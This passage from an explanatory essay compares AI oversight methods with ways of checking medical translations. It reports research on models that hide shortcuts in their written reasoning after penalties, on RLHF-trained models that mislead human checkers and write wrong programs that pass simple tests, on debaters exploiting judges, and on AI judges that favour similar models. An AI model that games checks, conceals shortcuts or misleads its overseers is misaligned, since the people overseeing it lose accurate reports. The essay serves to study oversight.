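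Mehandru and colleagues used nearly the same design when they had physicians judge Chinese sentences that the physicians' bilingual colleagues had already graded. Bowman and colleagues tried the design with multiple-choice questions, using an answer key in place of the experts. Some questions came from school and professional exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

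| | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People with the assistant did better than people or the assistant did alone, but they also became more confident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. On 84 questions, the combined vote was as confident as the scoring allowed, and about one in five of those answers was wrong. On the stories, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the assistant than without it, probably because they could ask it for a quotation and look that up in the story. They had few ways to check a claim about an unfamiliar exam subject.

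These results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the rest without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question and could abandon strategies that failed, but a hospital seldom gets such feedback.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who describe in ordinary language the software they want a model to build. The model drafts a requirements document, and an expert evaluates it. These users cannot fully specify the software they want, let alone verify the result. The hospital, by contrast, has an English discharge sheet that sets out exactly what the Chinese should say.

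### Explanations in place of back-translation

The nearest equivalent of a back-translation in AI work is an explanation. A model that has written a program can describe in plain English what the program does, and the user can compare that description with what they asked for.

Checking a program by reading a model's description of it has the same main weakness as back-translation, because the user judges the description and not the program. A model that describes its own program in the same conversation is also like a back-translator who has read the original, since it can repeat the user's request even if the program does something else. Giving only the program to a different model is closer to a proper back-translation, though that model may misread the program too.

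An overseer can question a model in ways that a fixed page of text does not allow. Bowman and colleagues' participants asked about individual facts before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Some restarted the conversation and asked the assistant separately whether each possible answer was true or false, which exposed contradictions. A buyer could not start over in this way with a human back-translator, who would remember the earlier questions.

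Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the user another English account of the work. But developers can make this account less informative by penalising what it reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly in its reasoning 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved.

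Translators do something similar when they choose stilted wording because its back-translation will raise no queries. In both cases, the people in charge lose information by punishing what the check reveals. A hospital can tell its translators that it won't hold harmless differences against them. Google's answer is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and it cites the accident as an example of why.

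### Spot checks and convincing mistakes

Developers can have experts check a random sample of a model's answers, just as a buyer can have a reviewer read a random sample of sentences. The same sampling formulas apply, with the same assumption that the reviewer recognises a mistake when she reads one. Training can make that assumption less reliable by making the model's mistakes more convincing.

Many developers train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to raise the predicted rating. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge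 each computer program. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often people approved wrong ones.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, model trained on ratings for this task | 41% | 65% |
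| Stories, model trained on general chatbot ratings | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

A larger spot check would not solve this problem. If these people checked ten times as many programs, the developer would learn more precisely how often they approve programs, but they would still approve nearly half of the wrong ones.

The programs show how a model can pass a check without doing good work. In a pilot study, people had typically tested a program by running it on two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, although the students wrote slightly more tests than before and took slightly longer. The programs had also become harder to read. A translation agency has much the same opportunity to pass without doing good work if it knows that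 its client always checks the first five pages.

The story results are less reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that scored the answers was not given the stories, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether the answer was right.

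When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not explain the whole original result. They reran only the version with general chatbot ratings and did not repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun that experiment.

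Their criticism makes the story experiment poor evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give the scoring model the text it needs. But a translation buyer is in that scoring model's position, because she can't compare the translation with the source text. The two sets of results are consistent if training against a check mostly improves what the check can detect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

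### Rubrics and track records

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, grades models on work its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It uses a rubric, a written list of what good work must contain, much as a translation reviewer uses a list of error types. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

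An average score on such a rubric can hide a fatal fault, as a translation score of 98 can. A research plan could meet nine of ten requirements and still reach worthless conclusions because it fails the tenth. In both cases, the remedy is to specify which faults fail the work regardless of its total score. Translation companies have spent decades refining one list of errors that they can apply to almost any text, but a research group needs a new rubric for each kind of task. Hong and colleagues say their method takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

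The extra work of grading by hand can reveal differences that benchmark scores miss. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Hong and colleagues found them 17 points apart when people graded their work. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and the researchers add that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. A translation agency misleads a buyer in a similar way when it saves its best translator for the test piece.

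A track record should be better evidence for a model than for an agency, because the user can run exactly the same version on the test and on the job. An agency can give the work to a cheaper translator after the contract is signed, while a model stays the same unless the provider quietly changes it. However, providers replace models quickly. Epoch's October results covered Claude Fable 5.1, and by November Epoch was testing Fable 5.2. A hospital that spent six months measuring one model's error rate in Somali might find that its supplier no longer offered that model.

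An AI developer's reputation, like a translation agency's, suffers only from mistakes that customers notice. Those mistakes can lose the developer customers, so it has a commercial reason to remove them first.

### Judges that share the worker's mistakes

A second AI model can check the first one's work cheaply, but it helps only with mistakes that it does not make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share mistakes. They started from an older measure,

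*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Their expected agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracy, if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and both be wrong on only 1%. If they actually agree on 94%, *k* is 0.67 and both are wrong on 7%. A user who relied on the second model to correct the first would then catch 3 mistakes in 10 instead of 9. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

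The researchers then had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate. Judges also favored similar models from other families, so a hospital that picks a judge from a different company may still not have an independent one.

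More worryingly, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. They compared each of 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and it did not establish what caused the correlation. If the trend holds for newer models, adding more AI judges will help less as the judges improve.

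Hong found a related problem at Epoch, where models preferred their own output to better work by people. An independent translation reviewer may also share the translator's training and habits, but she is not judging her own work.

A model can also benefit from training with a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones that had already learned the task. The stronger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed from their supervisors'. An overseer who is less capable overall can therefore still improve a model if she gets things right that it gets wrong.

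### Two models argue before a judge

A doctor who doesn't know Chinese could ask two translators to argue in English about the translation of a discharge sheet, then decide which is right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed supervising AI the same way. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

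*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

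Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Debate therefore helped judges correct themselves. But with about 100 judges per experiment, the margin of error is around ten points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was not statistically significant.

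Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less dependable. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities abandoned their answer more often than incorrect minorities adopted the correct one. The opposite happened in mixed panels, which is a reason to put different kinds of people on translation committees too.

Debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. These judges already knew much more about the subjects than the people did, so they had less to gain.

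Comparing debate with a single adviser may make debate look better than it is. Researchers usually make the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate by getting them to agree more often. A real model would not be wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore let one model give the answer it believed and another decide whether to criticise that answer. A weaker AI model then judged whether the answer was correct.

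The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges approved fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Most of this benefit came from a single independent critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Once they had a critic, the judges in those pairings also did less of their own checking, and they summarised the critic's disagreement instead of checking whether it was right.

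A ward can apply this to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer says only that the second line is wrong, the doctor must either trust that or ignore it. But if the reviewer says that the Chinese tells the patient to keep taking the kidney medicine, an interpreter can check by asking a Chinese reader what the sheet tells him to do. The tasks in this experiment were programs and puzzles, where a judge can often check a critic's example by working through it. Some disputes have no such example. The meaning of Christiano's Klingon word, for instance, depends on weak evidence from thousands of sentences.

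Models can also settle a disagreement together, much as two translators discuss a mismatch in a back-translation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did slightly worse for stronger ones. These figures come from one pair of models. An agreed answer is easier for a weak judge to follow, but if both models misread "hold" in the same way, they will have no disagreement to settle.

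### A proof that nobody needs to read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof had 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

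They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results, so neither a persuasive explanation nor the author's identity affects the outcome. People still have to confirm that the theorem's opening statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof has not assumed something it shouldn't. That takes expertise, but far less reading than going through the whole proof.

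Nobody can build such a checker for translation because neither English nor Chinese has exact rules for what a sentence means. On a ward, "Hold the kidney medicine" means not to give it, but someone carrying a bag of prescriptions could take it to mean keeping the medicine in hand. Two good translators may also choose different Chinese words without either being wrong. A program can prove that both texts contain the number 5, but not that a patient will understand which medicine the number refers to.

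Some AI tasks are close to the mathematical case. Elasky and colleagues used visual puzzles with one correct grid and programming problems with prepared tests, so a computer could grade every answer. Medical advice and research plans are more like translation, because someone with the right knowledge has to judge them. Ordinary software falls in between, because each test proves only that a program works on one input. A wrong program can easily pass two tests, so Wen and colleagues' programming problems came with 34 on average.

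Even a perfect checker can only check work against the requirements someone has written down. If a hospital asks for software that warns about dangerous doses, a programmer has to turn "dangerous" into exact conditions. A computer could then prove that the program follows those conditions, but not that they are the ones the doctors had in mind. Writing the conditions is a kind of translation, from English into a formal language, and a doctor who cannot read that language is in the same position as a buyer who cannot read a translation.

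A hospital can make part of its translation work easier to check. Bilingual reviewers could approve a Chinese sentence for "Stop taking [drug] until you have seen [doctor]" once, and software could then insert the names. A computer can verify that each sheet uses an approved sentence and the right drug. Unusual instructions would still need a translator.

### Where translation is a poor guide

Translation buyers can find experts easily. Millions of people read both English and Chinese, and the linguists in Brewster and colleagues' study corrected machine translations within minutes. A hospital can therefore test its cheaper checks against a bilingual person's verdict. AI developers can do the same with experts who still outperform the model. Once no expert does, developers will have to rely on methods they tested on easier tasks, without knowing whether those methods still work.

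Translators also adapt to a check much more slowly than a model in training does. Suppose one wrong answer in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the check. A translator who makes 20 mistakes in a year has about a 2% chance of producing one that year. A training run that scores a million wrong answers will include about 1,000 of these and reward the model for each. In an extreme case, Yan and colleagues' translation model learned to answer everything with the same hotel review. A check that has worked for years on human vendors may therefore fail quickly as a training target.

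Debate has had mixed results as a training method. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment they cite, models trained by debate exploited flaws in their scoring less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback did. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained the debaters in their own experiments, so their results don't show how well a judge would perform with debaters that had been trained against it.

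In other ways AI is easier to check than a translator. A user can run the same request 20 times in separate conversations for little money, and widely varying answers suggest guessing. A translator would charge more for 20 versions of a page and would remember the earlier ones. Developers can also test a model on thousands of old cases with known answers before it handles a new one. If it writes a program, they can run the program on spare data before relying on it.

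Repeating the translation does not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If it always translates "hold" as "keep taking", all 20 Chinese versions will agree with one another but be wrong. The doctor can learn more by having the model translate "Hold the kidney medicine" and, in a separate conversation, "Stop taking the kidney medicine until you have spoken to the kidney doctor". If the two versions have opposite meanings when translated back into English, she knows, without reading any Chinese, that something has gone wrong.
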